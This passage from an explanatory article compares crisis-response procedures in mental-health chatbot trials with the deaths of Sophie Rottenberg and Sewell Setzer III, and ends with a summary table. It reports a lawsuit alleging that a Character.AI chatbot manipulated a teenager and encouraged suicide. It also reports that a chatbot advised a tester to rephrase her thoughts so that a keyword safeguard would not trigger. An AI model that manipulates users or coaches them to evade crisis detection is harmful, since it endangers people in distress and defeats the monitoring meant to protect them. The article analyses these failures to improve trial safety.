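The trial's monitoring after enrolment is less convincing. Eylem-van Bergeijk and colleagues report that no participant's answers indicated worsening symptoms and that nobody asked the team for further help. But only 47 of the 79 students in the app group completed the final questionnaire, and 29 completed the one at three weeks, so a student who felt worse and stopped opening the app could easily have gone unnoticed. The chatbot was supposed to give crisis numbers to anyone who mentioned death or suicidal thoughts, but the paper doesn't report how often it did.

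*Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers* (Southwick, Gonzales and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomised 1,275 health workers at the University of Pennsylvania's health system to usual care or a text-messaging program. The 642 people in the program got monthly links to mental health resources and "bimonthly" questionnaires about depression and anxiety. If someone reported suicidal thoughts in a survey or a text, the university's employee assistance program tried up to three times within three days to contact them for an assessment. Certain words about self-harm also triggered an automatic message with crisis resources. An independent three-member safety board oversaw the procedure.

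The plan specifies who calls and how many times, which many chatbot studies do not. But "bimonthly" can mean twice a month or once every two months. Depending on which is meant, someone whose suicidal thoughts begin the day after a questionnaire could wait about two weeks or two months before anyone asks again.

The published evaluation covers how usable and welcome the texts were, so it doesn't show how many workers triggered a call or answered one. An employer's program may reach people easily because it has their contact details, but it may also discourage honesty. A nurse who fears for her job could hesitate to say in a survey that she is suicidal if she knows a service connected to her employer will call her. Researchers could let participants choose between that service and an outside one.

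In all four studies, the team had arranged for a person to contact at least some of the participants who disclosed a crisis. The Woebot trial instead relied on software that offered helplines when it flagged a message.

### Deaths outside research

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had complained to her parents of anxiety and poor sleep the previous autumn. She moved in with them in Ithaca, New York, and they helped her find a therapist.

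Rottenberg had confided in ChatGPT for months, using instructions from Reddit that made it play a therapist called Harry. She had told it that she intended to kill herself after Thanksgiving, her mother, Laura Reiley, said in an interview with Hepburn. Reiley told Connecticut Public (2026) that Rottenberg's parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her family learned of the conversations, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages, only months after her death, when her friend asked to look at her laptop.

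In a trial like Therabot's, someone would have been reading her messages. A classifier would probably have flagged a statement that direct, and at least two months passed between Thanksgiving and her death. A call might have given someone the chance to help, but nobody can know whether it would have saved her. She had hidden her thoughts from a therapist she met in person, and she might have ignored a stranger's call. She might also have written less openly if she had known that people would read her messages.

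Her death is relevant to one assumption in the Sona study. Glasner and colleagues suggest involving a participant's existing provider where that is safe. This is sensible, but the provider may not know what is in the chatbot transcript. Staff should not treat a disclosure as less urgent because the participant has a therapist. With the participant's permission, they should make sure the therapist knows about it.

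Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after using a companion chatbot on Character.AI. A lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had manipulated him emotionally and encouraged suicide. In May 2025 a judge rejected the defendants' argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages, but did not decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

Character.AI later began stopping conversations when users typed certain words, Hepburn found when she tested it. Users could continue by avoiding those words, and one of its chatbots advised her to phrase her thoughts differently. Character.AI did not react when she entered an indirect sentence that had triggered Therabot's emergency response in a sample conversation. A safeguard like this teaches people in distress to hide the words that would alert anyone monitoring them. In a trial, it would make a crisis harder for the classifier to detect,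 so a committee should ask what participants have to do to resume a conversation after it stops.

These deaths can't show how often consumer chatbots contribute to suicide. Other users believe a chatbot kept them alive. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites a woman who told the *Boston Globe* that ChatGPT had several times stopped her from killing herself. Both kinds of story come from people who had a reason to speak publicly, and neither shows what would have happened without the chatbot.

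The trials cannot show that human contact prevents deaths. About 1,400 people used Therabot or Sona in these studies. At the general US suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of deaths among them in a month is about 0.02. Even if their risk were ten times higher, it would be about 0.2. A month without a death would therefore be the most likely result whether or not anyone read the conversations.

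The table sets the trials' crisis procedures beside the two deaths.

| Case | What triggered a response | Who responded | How fast | How many they reached | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 106 users | A worrying message, found by staff or software | The research team, by call or text | Near real time, with no average given | 15 safety interventions, with no count of people | How many people answered, and how they fared |
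| Sona, first phase | A score of 1 or more on item 9 | A clinician, by telephone | 11.2 minutes on average | 25 of 81 people | How much danger the other 56 were in |
| Sona, second phase | The same score, or a conversation that the classifier flagged | A clinician, by telephone, text or email | 11.5 minutes on average for the 91 alerts with a recorded time | 73 of 172 people | How long the other alerts waited, and what the classifier missed |
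| Cerina, students excluded at entry | Suicidal thoughts on the first questionnaire | The university's well-being service | Not reported | 19 of 26 people | Whether enrolled students who stopped answering got worse |
| Pennsylvania health workers, 642 in the program | Suicidal thoughts in a survey or text | The employee assistance program | "Promptly", with up to three attempts in three days | Not reported | How many workers needed a call |
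| Sophie Rottenberg | Nothing alerted a person | Nobody | No response | Nobody tried | Whether a call would have helped |
| Sewell Setzer III | Nothing alerted a clinician or researcher | No clinician or researcher | No response | Nobody tried | How far the chatbot contributed to his death |
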